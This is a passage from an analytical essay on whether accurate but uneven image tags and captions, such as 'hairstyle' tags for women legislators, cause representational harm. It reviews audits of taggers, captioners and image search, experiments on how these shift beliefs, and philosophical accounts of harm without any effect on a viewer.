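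Companies also change their vocabularies. In 2020, Google removed "man" and "woman" from its labels, saying that nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* reports that when Barlas, Krahn and colleagues resubmitted the grey T-shirt portraits in August 2021, Google's tagger returned no gender or age tags and no longer used "beauty". It had added "mammal" and "vertebrate", which are true of every person in the database but would seldom be useful. Clarifai's tagger had stopped using "attractive" for these portraits but had started using "beautiful".

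If onlookers' judgments decide whether the tag "woman" is true, Google's tagger now leaves out a true tag far more often than it did in 2018. But it does so for everyone, so the old gap between men and women is gone. Some users will find the new tagger less useful, but few people would call it less fair. People mostly object to tags being left out unequally.

### Captions and chance

Wang and colleagues tried to make the same comparison for ordinary photographs, since portraits are unusual. They used 17,360 COCO photographs captioned by a system called VinVL. For each of up to 500 common types of object, they selected the photographs that showed both the object and a person, and recorded whether the caption mentioned the object. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a mention. The factors included the group of the largest person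 in the picture, along with controls for the object's size and position. Any effect of the group is a difference that the object's size and position don't explain.

They reported such a difference for 23 types of object when comparing men and women, and for 20 when comparing lighter and darker skin. Those counts are hard to interpret because, even if group membership made no difference, about 25 of the 500 tests would give a positive result by chance if they all used a proper 95% confidence interval.

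The researchers probably ran far fewer than 500 tests. They fitted their models on 1,000 random selections, each containing 70% of the photographs. They dropped a type of object unless more than 900 of these selections included both captions that mentioned it and captions that didn't. A one-sentence caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so many types may have been dropped. If only 200 were left, we would expect 10 results by chance, and 23 would look impressive.

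The same random selections also produced the confidence intervals, which pulls in the other direction. Any two selections share many photographs, so their results differ less than results from fresh sets of photographs would. For a simple average, the spread across selections of 70% is only

√(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.65

of the true standard error. If the intervals covered the middle 95% of the results, they would be about two-thirds as wide as they should be, and roughly 20% of tests would be positive by chance.

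| Types of object tested | Chance results at 5% | Chance results at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 100 |
| 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 |

The 20% figure is approximate, because a regression with 1,001 factors may not behave like an average. But on plausible assumptions, chance could account for all 23 and all 20. The results for ties and dresses are more believable than the totals because they fit a stereotype, but anyone looking through 23 objects can expect to find a few that do.

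Wang and colleagues say they wanted to develop ways of measuring harm, not audit VinVL, so it would be unfair to treat the counts as a failed audit. They also report a simpler comparison of how often captions leave out people in the foreground altogether. The captions left out people with darker skin 1.1 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so this is not clear evidence of a difference.

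### Mistakes and silence in newer models

Vision-language models can describe a picture at any length the user wants, so a lack of space no longer explains every omission. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, which tested six open models in 2026, measures errors and omissions separately. It counts captions as errors if they give the wrong gender or name both genders for one person, but it counts a caption that says only "person" as correct. Its *reveal rate* measures how often the captions mention gender at all.

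When the prompt contained no examples, the error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points for every model on both sets of captioned photographs. Such captions now seem to rarely state the wrong gender, at least when one person is clearly visible. The models did much worse when they had to predict "his" or "her" in sentences about people at work. In pictures of two people, one model's error rate was 45 points higher for women, and another's was 36 points higher for men. Error rates in captions may therefore be low partly because the models can leave gender out.

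Leaving out a person's gender is sometimes right. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) made pictures of workers whose gender nobody could see, for example because a mask covered the face. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models tested almost never mentioned gender, which was correct because the pictures didn't show it. When asked to guess the gender, all four models chose "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The results of an audit that uses a single prompt may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model.

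Models still describe men's and women's professions differently. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, with ten for each combination of occupation, gender and one of five racial groups. They asked several models for 16 descriptions of each photograph. The models tended to use "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women. Each occupation had as many women as men, so prevalence in the photographs cannot explain this. But the researchers counted words and did not check each description, so the models may have left out some women's professions, or they may have called female doctors nurses, which would be an ordinary mistake. The models also used "tie" and "suit" more for men and "blouse" and "makeup" more for women, but those differences may have been present in the photographs.

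The same uncertainty affects descriptions of crime. Girrbach and colleagues found crime-related words nearly three times as often in model-written captions of men as in those of women. They did not count how many of the pictures showed crimes, but they judged that the model added little to the difference.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, when prompts concerned disability, models added the most guesses about feelings or abilities when describing white men and kept closest to the visible facts when describing Black women. On the accuracy view, the Black women got the better descriptions. Leaving out guesses about them was not an error of omission, even though their inner lives got less attention as a result.

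### Naming race only for some people

The clearest recent case of selective description concerns race. Huang and colleagues found that "Black" and "Asian" featured prominently in descriptions of Black and Asian people, while "white" appeared far less often in descriptions of white people. If one accepts the researchers' racial categories, a true word for the person's race was available for every photograph. Prevalence is therefore 100% for each group, and the groups differ only in mention rate.

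*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested models on 50 generated scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman in otherwise similar surroundings. The models often called the Black subjects "Black" or "African-American", but did not call the white subjects "white" or "Caucasian". Since the four versions of each scene were nearly identical, the size and position of objects can't explain the difference.

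*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) examined captions that people had written for photographs, and cites earlier work showing that people, too, are more likely to mention race when the person shown isn't white. When a caption did call someone white, it also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time. Most captioning systems of that time never mentioned race. One never produced the word "Japanese", which appeared 69 times in its training captions, though it did produce "soaked", which appeared 61 times. Those systems treated the groups alike by leaving race out for everyone, but newer, more verbose models have brought the difference back.

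A reasonable defence of the habit is that people usually mention what is unexpected. They will say that a scooter is yellow, but not that a banana is. In a country where most people are white, a listener learns more from "Black" than from "white". A model that followed the rule "mention what is unusual" would apply one standard to everybody and still produce unequal mention rates. The captions that contrast a white person with someone else fit this rule well.

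But the rule depends on who counts as usual, and the models did not learn this from the photographs. White people made up a fifth of the pictures that Huang and colleagues used, the same share as each of the other groups. A user in Lagos or Seoul would also find "white" more informative than the word the models supply. If the assumption that people are white unless someone says otherwise comes from the training data, then the rule treats groups differently even though its wording is the same for everyone. Someone who holds the accuracy view can still say that every word in these descriptions is true, but would find it much harder to argue that the models applied the same standard to everyone.

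## Whether one-sided but accurate pictures and descriptions change what people think

Katzman and colleagues cite no experiment for their claim that readers learn from tags what matters about a group. The nearest experiments are mostly about image search. Even if every picture in the results for "nurse" shows a real nurse, the page can mislead by showing too many women or too few. But a page of mostly women need not mislead anyone, since most nurses are women. Someone who holds the accuracy view can object to misleading pages without giving up that view, so an experiment tests it only if the pages are one-sided but match the real proportions.

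### How closely image search matches the world

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's pictures of 45 occupations with American labour statistics. It used the top 100 results for each occupation in July 2013, and three online workers labelled every picture. The share of women in the pictures roughly matched their share of the jobs. In an occupation where women held half the jobs, they would appear in about 45% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The gap was much larger for some occupations. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11% of the pictures of chief executives but 27% of actual chief executives. For authors the figures were 25% and 56%. Women were overrepresented in the pictures of telemarketers, at 64% of the pictures and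 50% of the jobs.

Kay and colleagues also suspected that image search exaggerates gender imbalances, making a mostly male job look even more male. Their evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and a later audit of 105 occupations, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), suggests the opposite. It found men overrepresented in the pictures for most jobs, but HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, notes that the pictures showed on average a more even mix of men and women than the jobs themselves. Both findings can be true if Google shows a few women in trades that employ hardly any and too few in jobs that employ many. Valley News reported that the pictures for chief executives had barely changed since 2013, with women in 10% of them although they held 28% of the posts.

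Two other audits found gaps of a similar size. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) estimated that women would appear in 42% of the pictures for a job in which they held half the posts, and that people of colour would appear in 16% of the pictures for a job in which they held 22%. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's pictures with official employment figures for 685 occupations. Averaged across these occupations, men made up 57.5% of the faces in the pictures and 54% of the workforce. These percentages are converted from the paper's averages of 0.15 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 (all female) to 1 (all male).

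In politics, by contrast, *Finding the white male* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2024) found that women made up about 29% of the people shown in image searches for legislators in 56 countries, slightly more than their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The pictures significantly underrepresented women for 20 of the 84 chambers and overrepresented them for 21.

| Audit | Compared | Women in pictures | Women in reality |
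|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | A job half filled by women | 45% | 50% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | A job half filled by women | 42% | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | 105 occupations together | 40% | 46% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Average of 685 occupations | 42.5% | 46% |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | Lower or single chambers | 29% | 27% |

Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that search engines accurately mirror most parliaments. That seems generous, because the correlation between women's share of the pictures and their share of the seats was only 0.37 for lower chambers and 0.52 for upper ones. The average looks good largely because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A gap also had to be fairly large to count as significant. The pictures for the US Senate understated women's share by 5.8 percentage points, which was only just significant.

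The benchmark also matters. People searching from America get pictures from around the world, and researchers at the University of Washington later found that adding "United States" to a search widened the gender gap for some occupations.

A page can show the right number of women and still give a wrong idea of them, because individual pictures can be false too. Kay and colleagues noticed that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not work in construction. They also had people rate the top pictures of men and women for each job. The raters found pictures that went against the job's stereotype slightly less professional and less appropriate, though their own prejudices may partly explain this.

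Age is an even clearer case of distortion. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google, Wikipedia and other sites. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Searching for pictures of occupations strengthened people's age-related gender bias and affected whom they preferred to hire, according to *Biased Algorithms*, a news report on the study. This is good evidence that unrepresentative pictures can do damage even if each is a genuine photograph, but it doesn't show what representative pictures would do.

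### How much the pictures change people's estimates

Kay and colleagues ran the simplest test. They asked people what percentage of the workers in various jobs were women, waited two weeks, showed them a page of eight pictures for the same job, and asked again. They had chosen the number of women on each page themselves. A regression then gave

later estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 × women's share of the page + 0.803 × earlier estimate.

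Someone who first answered 30% would be expected to say 31.5% after seeing a page with no women and 38.5% after seeing a page with only women. *Representativeness and face-ism* repeats the usual summary of this result, that search results can shift perceptions by about 7%. That shift is the 7-point difference between the estimates after an all-male page and an all-female one. Google's actual errors were much smaller than the gap between those pages. Showing 45% women instead of 50% would lower an estimate by about a third of a point, and showing 11% of chief executives as women instead of 27% would lower it by 1.1 points.

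People's first estimates were already good, accounting for 72% of the variation in the true figures, so they had little left to learn from the pictures. Kay and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They asked for the second estimate right after showing the pictures, so nobody knows how long this small effect lasted.

Rohrbach and colleagues found a larger effect. They showed 304 Americans and 303 Britons a mock page of Google results for the lower house of their national legislature. The page included nine pictures of people, and participants had to look at it for at least 20 seconds. Some saw equal numbers of men and women, and others saw about nine men for every woman. Everyone estimated women's share of the seats before and after seeing the page. The change in estimates differed between the two groups by 11.1 percentage points in America and 11.7 in Britain. In a second experiment,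 with 781 Americans, the difference was 11.5 points, and a page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by 7.5 points.

Neither page was accurate. Women held 29% of the seats in the US House of Representatives, but one page showed them as roughly 10% of members and the other as roughly 50%. On average, people who saw the balanced page guessed women's share almost exactly right, while those who saw the mostly male page guessed 10.9 points too low. If the effect is linear between those two results, people who saw a page with the true 29% would have guessed about six points too low. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that accurate pages may not produce accurate beliefs.

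In the same experiment, people who gave lower estimates of women's share also rated women as less electable and felt that the government listened less to people like themselves. The estimated effects of the male page through these lower estimates were small, at 0.17 on an eleven-point scale of electability and 0.19 on a five-point scale of political influence. They are also less certain than the page's effect on the estimates, because the researchers could assign the pages at random but not the estimates. Something else about the people who gave low estimates may explain their pessimism.

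In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pictures of people in little-known jobs: chandlers, drapers, perukers (wigmakers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). Each participant saw a page with 90% men for some jobs and a page with equal numbers of men and women for others. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They chose a woman 58% of the time after balanced pages and 31% of the time after mostly male pages.

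Most of that gap arose because the balanced pages changed people's minds. Participants already assumed that these workers were men, and the male pages barely changed that assumption. When Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 137 other people pages with 70% women, answers shifted towards women.

The results of the three experiments are more consistent than they first appear. The table shows how each result changes when women's share of the page rises from about 10% to 50%.

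| Experiment | Subject | Effect of the more balanced page |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Familiar jobs | Estimate of women's share rises by 2.8 points (from the regression) |
| Rohrbach and colleagues | The national parliament | Estimate of women's share rises by 11 to 12 points |
| Vlasceanu and Amodio | Obscure trades | 27 points more answers that a woman is likelier to do the job |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because people had only two answers to choose from, so a small change in belief can switch someone from one to the other. Still, the order makes sense, because people learn most from pictures when they know least about the subject. They already know about doctors from meeting them, so a page of pictures of doctors has less effect.

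These figures also allow a rough guess at how uneven tags could affect people's estimates through search. Suppose an archive holds pictures of 100 male and 100 female executives, and a tagger correctly attaches "executive" to 60 of the men and 20 of the women. A search for "executive" then returns 80 pictures, and a quarter of them show women. Compared with a balanced page, these results would lower people's estimates of women's share by about 2 percentage points if they respond as they did to the familiar jobs in Kay's study, and by about 7 if they respond as they did to parliaments.

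Vlasceanu and Amodio think that the effects of everyday exposure may add up, since people see many such pages. That is plausible, but people may see fewer than one would expect. *Perceptions in Pixels* examined real searches and found that open-ended searches for people made up less than 5% of unique queries. Earlier work cited in *Representativeness and face-ism* found that people with sexist attitudes were less likely to notice gender bias in image results, so the people most inclined to accept a skewed page may also be less likely than others to correct for it.

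### When a true belief could still do harm

A page that accurately shows few women in a job might lower someone's estimate of how many there are. That person would have learned something true, which is hard to call a harm by itself. For accurate pages, changes in how people treat others and feel about their own prospects would be better evidence of harm.

To test whether the pictures affected how people treat men and women, Vlasceanu and Amodio then asked participants to choose between a male and a female applicant for each trade. Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing a balanced page than after seeing a male one. In a further experiment with 128 people, participants chose more women after seeing pages with mostly women than after seeing pages with mostly men.

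This result is hard to reconcile with the accuracy view. If nine in ten perukers were men, the male page would be accurate, and so would the belief that perukers are usually men, but neither would be a good reason to prefer the man when one man and one woman have applied. A woman could miss out on a job because of an accurate page, which would be an allocational harm.

But the experiment doesn't show that the male pages were accurate, because Vlasceanu and Amodio took the proportions of men and women from searches for the word "person" in countries with more or less gender equality, and did not try to match the actual make-up of the trades. Participants also faced an odd choice between two pictures of strangers for a job they knew nothing about. Jussim claims that stereotypes matter little when people have clear information about an individual. If he is right, the effect should be much smaller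 with real applications. However, employers do sometimes choose between applicants who look equally good on paper.

Pictures can also affect people's sense of belonging in an occupation, an effect that is harder to dismiss as ignorance. Metaxa and colleagues showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour and asked them how well they would fit into the occupation. Their answers depended on both proportions and on their own race and gender. Metaxa says in Stanford HAI's *Danaë Metaxa* (2021) that women and people of colour are more likely to feel alienated when the pictures underrepresent people like them.

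A woman who sees nine men and one woman on a page of engineers may feel unwelcome whether or not the page is accurate. If it is accurate, she has also learned something useful about the workplace, and hiding it from her would not clearly help her. The feeling could still harm her and women as a group, particularly if it puts capable people off the job. But feeling out of place while looking at pictures need not lead someone to give up a career, and this experiment measured only the feeling.

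The 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues is closer to tagging because it compared pictures with words. The researchers had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each. Some used Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and others used Google News and uploaded a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Afterwards, everyone rated the gender they associated with each occupation on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

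The researchers measured how strong these associations were, regardless of direction. Associations were 0.06 stronger in the group that searched for pictures than in either of the others, and the group that searched for text did not differ from the control group. The difference could be larger for a single job. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. The researchers also tested how quickly people link men with science and women with the arts. The group that searched for pictures showed more bias than the control group, but not significantly more than the group that read text, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

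A stronger association can still be accurate. If most models are women, −0.62 may be closer to the truth than −0.32. So the experiment shows that pictures affect beliefs more than text does, but it doesn't show whether they make those beliefs less accurate.

The difference is most likely because a written description can leave out a person's gender, which a photograph usually shows. A sighted user can see that the person tagged "executive" is a man. A blind user who relies on Google's tags, which no longer include "man" or "woman", may hear "executive" and "suit" without learning the person's gender. That user could hardly learn to associate executives with men from uneven tags, unless other words revealed the person's gender.

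### True descriptions in words

Two studies of women politicians came closer to testing the complaint about "hairstyle" tags, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Objectifying Sarah Palin* (2009), the psychologists Nathan Heflick and Jamie Goldenberg asked people to write about either Palin, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, or the actress Angelina Jolie. Some wrote about the woman's appearance and others about her as a person. Writing about appearance led people to see the woman as less competent and less fully human. In Palin's case it also made them less willing to vote for the Republican ticket.

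For *Who Cares What They Wear?* (2014), Danny Hayes, Jennifer Lawless and Carrie Baitinger read local newspaper coverage of nearly 350 US House campaigns and found that it mentioned women's appearance no more often than men's. In a national survey experiment, they also found that unflattering coverage of a candidate's looks lowered people's opinion of the candidate, but hurt women no more than men.

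The results are compatible because the studies asked people to do different things. Writing only about a woman's looks is close to what Whiteley calls fixation, whereas a voter reading a news story sees a remark about clothes among other information. The Palin study also had no male politician for comparison, so it can't show by itself that women suffer more from this kind of attention.

A single "hairstyle" tag seems more like the passing remark. It isn't even unflattering, and Hayes and colleagues give no reason to think it would do a congresswoman much harm. However, their finding that men and women suffer equally doesn't mean that an uneven tagger would harm them equally. Even if readers had no double standard and each mention of appearance did the same small damage to anyone, a tagger that mentioned hair for 54% of the women and 4% of the men would do more than thirteen times as much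 damage to women as to men, because women got the tag more often.

A true statement can teach people something doubtful. In *"Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math" Implies That Boys Are Probably Better* (2018), Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman gave adults summaries of real evidence that girls and boys are equally good at mathematics. Some summaries said that girls were as good as boys, and others that boys were as good as girls. Readers attributed more natural ability to the gender named second, which served as the standard of comparison. Summaries about verbal ability had the same effect. Yet people said that such sentences favoured neither gender when the researchers asked them directly.

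Both sentences state the same fact, so accuracy can't explain why they had different effects. Because people saw no bias in the wording, they were poorly placed to resist it. This supports the general idea behind Katzman and colleagues' argument, that a choice among true words can change what people believe. It supports their particular claim about tags less well, because "as good as" makes a comparison and a list of tags such as "hair, suit, smile" does not.

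### Experiments with tags

Wang, Bai and colleagues, who also surveyed people about stereotypical objects, tested whether tags change people's beliefs. They asked 600 people to imagine searching their phone's photo album for an object, such as an oven. Each person saw eight pictures, five of which contained the object. For some people, the other three showed women and had been wrongly tagged by the software as containing an oven. Others saw men in those three pictures, or saw the same women after a search for "bowl". A second version of the experiment replaced ovens and bowls with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

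Wang, Bai and colleagues then asked participants who uses ovens more, who is more likely to be a homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also measured participants' feelings towards women and agreement with sexist statements that sound kind. They had participants tag and caption new pictures to test whether biased software might lead people to produce biased training data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant effect on any of these measures.

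This is weak evidence that tags are harmless. Every picture on the page carried a note saying "In image" or "Not in image", so participants knew which results were mistakes, and people have little reason to learn about women from something they know to be an error. A correct tag comes with no such warning. The groups were also too small to detect a slight effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experimenter needs about

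*n* = 16/*d*²

people in each. With 200 per group, *d* is about 0.28. A smaller effect would often have escaped notice, and one page of pictures probably has a smaller effect than that.

People did object to the errors when asked about them. In a separate study, 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found various mistakes, from 0 to 9. Mistakes that fitted a stereotype scored 0.62 higher than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 among women and indistinguishable from zero among men. A study of 300 people, which asked about feelings such as shame and irritation, found differences of 0.67 for women and 0.33 for men. Because the researchers had pointed out the pattern to these participants, their answers are better evidence of how someone might feel on reading about biased tags in the news than of how a user reacts to seeing a few tags in passing.

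It isn't clear how far this would carry over to correct tags. A woman may resent software that wrongly tags a picture of her "oven" but not mind the same tag on a picture of her baking. Still, participants' explanations in the earlier survey suggest that people could find accurate tags harmful too. When they explained why an object was a stereotype, 45% of their reasons were descriptive, for example that women often carry handbags. When they explained why a stereotype was harmful, the most common reasons concerned what men or women are not supposed to do, followed by what they are supposed to do. One participant wrote of dining tables, "It puts women in a box", and someone could make the same complaint about an accurate tag.

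None of these experiments changed the distribution of correct tags and nothing else. The image-search studies changed which pictures people saw, the studies of politicians changed what people wrote or read about a candidate, and Wang, Bai and colleagues used false tags. The survey of fair tags by Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, since each participant saw a single portrait. The missing experiment would not be hard to design. It could use 50 portraits of women and 50 of men in the same job, with tags that independent judges had confirmed as correct. Participants would see the same portraits in the same order, but with different tags:

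- **Uneven tags.** Women get more tags about hair and men get more about work, at rates like those in the congressional audit.
- **Even tags.** The same words appear equally often overall, but at the same rate for women and men.
- **No hair tags.** Both groups get only tags about work and surroundings, again at equal rates.
- **No tags.** Participants see only the portraits.

Afterwards, participants would see new portraits without tags. They might say what they noticed first, choose speakers for a conference, and estimate how many of the women and men held senior posts. Repeating these tasks a week later would show whether any effect lasted.

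If the uneven tags changed people's answers about women and the even tags did not, that would directly support Katzman and colleagues. If the even tags did as much harm as the uneven ones, and removing hair tags prevented it, the word itself would be causing the harm. Whiteley's idea that a small shift of emphasis can activate an existing stereotype would then explain the results better than anything readers learn from the pattern of tags. A separate version with neckties could compare a tagger that mentions every visible tie with one that never mentions ties, to test differences that come only from prevalence.

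To detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of its four groups, or 6,400 in total. That is more than ten times as many as Wang, Bai and colleagues recruited for their test of beliefs. A null result from a smaller study would add little to what is already known.

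## Whether a group can be harmed when no viewer is affected

Suppose a parliament runs the invented "hairstyle" tagger on its portraits, and the tagger correctly attaches the word to 54 of 100 women and 4 of 100 men. A technician accidentally deletes the file of tags before anyone opens or searches it. If the tags still harmed women, harm doesn't require a change in anyone's beliefs, feelings or conduct. If they didn't, the case against correct tags needs evidence of how the tags affect people.

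The question would matter even if many people read the tags. The missing experiment, run with thousands of participants, could find that people who saw uneven tags think, feel and act just like those who saw even ones. Critics who believe that harm requires an effect on someone should then drop the complaint, while other critics could keep it but would have to explain what the harm consists of.

### Harm at the moment of output

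Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, place the harm very early. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the *locutionary act* is saying those words in that order. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying them, here making a request. The *perlocutionary effects* are whatever happens in the world as a result, such as someone passing the salt, or passing the pepper instead.

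In this scheme, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are illocutionary acts, and representational harm is their perlocutionary effect. The harm occurs when these acts further entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some people more power, status, privileges, resources and opportunities than others. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches such a hierarchy as soon as a system produces it, because the output reproduces a representation of the world that involves the hierarchy. On this view, the entrenchment doesn't depend on whether readers' beliefs change. If this is right and the "hairstyle" tags stereotyped women, the harm occurred before the technician deleted the file.

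It is doubtful that entrenchment is an effect of stereotyping. An effect can fail to occur, as when someone asks for the salt and nobody passes it. But a system that produces a stereotype has entrenched a hierarchy by definition, so no observation could show otherwise. Saint-Croix (2022), in *Rumination and Wronging*, gives a useful test for a similar problem about beliefs. If an alleged extra wrong depends entirely on something we have already counted, we are probably describing the same wrong twice. By that test, "entrenchment" seems to be another name for stereotyping.

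A defender could answer that some effects are immediate. If a city puts up another statue of a man, women's share of the statues falls before anyone sees it. If a hierarchy consists partly of a society's public images and descriptions, each new one changes the hierarchy immediately. This is probably the best case for the view, but it depends on the statue being public. The deleted file was never part of anything people could see, and nobody's power, status or opportunities changed when the tagger saved it.

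Some speech acts change a person's standing as soon as someone performs them. When an official pronounces two people married, their legal status changes. Speech act theorists call such acts *declarations*, and performing one requires authority. Corvi and colleagues cite an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that language systems lack this authority. A tag is closer to an assertion, which usually changes nothing if nobody hears it.

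Corvi and colleagues' own theory of meaning makes the difficulty worse. They refuse to attribute intentions to software, so they say the meaning of its output depends on *uptake*, which is how a human hearer understands it. No one read the deleted file, so it is hard to see how its contents meant anything, let alone stereotyped anyone.

Correct tags would be a difficult case for this account even if people read them. Corvi and colleagues accept that one can regard image taggers as language systems, with the tags as the language. But they distinguish entrenching a hierarchy from *activating* it, which only takes mentioning the hierarchy or one of its groups. Asking where the local gay community likes to meet, for example, activates a hierarchy harmlessly. To entrench one, an output must do more, such as present the hierarchy as right, give a reason for it or encourage people to act on it.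 The tag "hairstyle" doesn't even mention women. Only the contrast between 54 and 4 could suggest that looks matter most about women, and no single output contains that contrast.

Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied particular outputs, not distributions. They believe their framework could cover distributions if it dealt with propositions instead of utterances, but they leave this to future work. Anyone who attempts this will have to explain how a tagger can express a proposition that appears in none of its outputs.

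### Harm as a change in someone's mind

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, take nearly the opposite view. They surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that almost all of them referred to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They argue that the harm itself lies in changes to how people think and feel about a group, which may be their own, and that the behaviour is only a sign of it. For example, people may consider fewer careers or become anxious about confirming a stereotype.

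In one of their examples, an algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk but still considers them suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocational harm. There may be a representational harm if the rating wrongly leads the applicant to think badly of themselves, which can happen only if they learn of it. On this account, the deleted file harmed nobody, and the case against correct tags depends entirely on what researchers find out about people.

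Researchers would have to look for many kinds of effect before concluding that no viewer was affected. The image-search experiments mostly measured estimates, associations and choices between applicants. A null result on those would not rule out an effect on women's own ambitions or anxiety. Chien and Danks point out that an effect may be too small to worry about in one person and still matter across a group, for example if many people become slightly less likely to apply for a job. Conversely, one person may be badly discouraged while the group's figures hardly change.

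On Chien and Danks's account, whether these harms occur is an empirical question, but developers may struggle to detect them. Chien and Danks list validated psychological questionnaires for several of the harms, but warn that surveying users after every interaction would annoy them and bias their answers. They expect that developers will often have to infer psychological changes from changes in behaviour.

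They also warn that a link between a group and something negative isn't always objectionable. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may be permissible as a description of the present economy, and it could help governments design policies that widen access to credit. Removing the link could do damage if lenders then approved loans without giving borrowers the support they need. Likewise, a researcher studying how few women work on building sites needs "hard hat" tags to be split between women and men as unevenly as the jobs are.

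This warning is a reason not to treat an uneven pattern as harmful in itself, though it doesn't prove that harm requires a change in someone's mind. Chien and Danks argue that researchers have paid too much attention to behaviour, but their argument doesn't show that an insult nobody notices is harmless.

### Acts that demean

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning, which comes from its context and history, and not on what the person who did it intended or how anyone reacted.

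Suppose a bus company makes Black passengers sit at the back, in a country that once segregated its buses. The rule demeans them even if the manager has no ill will and every passenger shrugs it off. A rule that made passengers whose surnames begin with A to M sit there would be silly, but it would demean nobody.

Hellman's view suits software better than most accounts of insult do because it doesn't depend on intentions. The philosophers DiFranco and Morgan, for example, discuss people who use slurs when talking to themselves, or to bigots who are already as vicious as they can be. They argue that these slurs are objectionable, even though nobody is measurably affected, because they express a morally defective attitude. An image tagger has no attitude to express, so this argument doesn't apply to it. On Hellman's view, a critic could instead ask what it means, in our society, for a company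 to describe women legislators by their hair and men by their jobs. Given how long people have judged women by their looks, these descriptions could well demean women even if every word is true.

However, social meaning depends on how people would generally understand a practice. The bus rule is demeaning because people in that country would generally see it as a put-down, even if a particular passenger doesn't mind. The "hairstyle" pattern, though, may be visible only to an auditor. On Hellman's view, critics don't have to prove that the pattern changed readers, but they still need some reason to think that people would recognise it as demeaning if they saw it. People may disagree about that, since some will think "hairstyle" means only that the software detected hair.

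Hellman's theory is also about wrongs, whereas Katzman and colleagues claim that there is a harm. An act could demean women without leaving them worse off. One could reply that being treated as a lesser person is itself a lower standing, and so a way of being worse off. This seems right for a forgotten law that bars women from juries, because women have fewer legal rights while it is in force, even if no one remembers it. But a company's tags don't have the force of law. Hellman's view therefore gives critics a fairly good argument that uneven tags can be wrong without affecting anyone, and a weaker argument that they can be harmful.

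### Whether a true belief can wrong someone

Even if tags can harm a group only through their readers, a reader's belief might be enough, even if the reader never acts on it. Marušić and White (2018) observe in *How can beliefs wrong* that it is insulting to believe that others are inherently inferior because of their race or sex. They think this holds even if the believer respects those people's rights and those people never learn of the belief. Somebody still has to hold the belief, so this argument doesn't apply to the deleted file. But it would mean that critics need experiments to show only that tags produce such beliefs, not that women lost jobs or confidence as a result.

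Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, defend the idea that a belief can wrong someone with a story about a recovering alcoholic. He has been sober for eight months and gets through a reception without drinking, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells it and believes that he has relapsed. If she went on believing this, he would not be satisfied by an apology for not asking him first or for letting the belief show in her eyes. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief itself wrongs him, not anything she did before or after forming it.

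They don't think that *justified* beliefs can wrong people, though. If the wife said she was sorry for her belief but her evidence had been impeccable, it would not be much of an apology. They reconcile the two claims by arguing that moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. Their example is John Hope Franklin, a Black member of an elite club in Washington whom another member mistook for staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the odds favoured the guess. Similar odds might justify a belief about the weather, but on their view the odds did not justify the belief that Franklin was staff.

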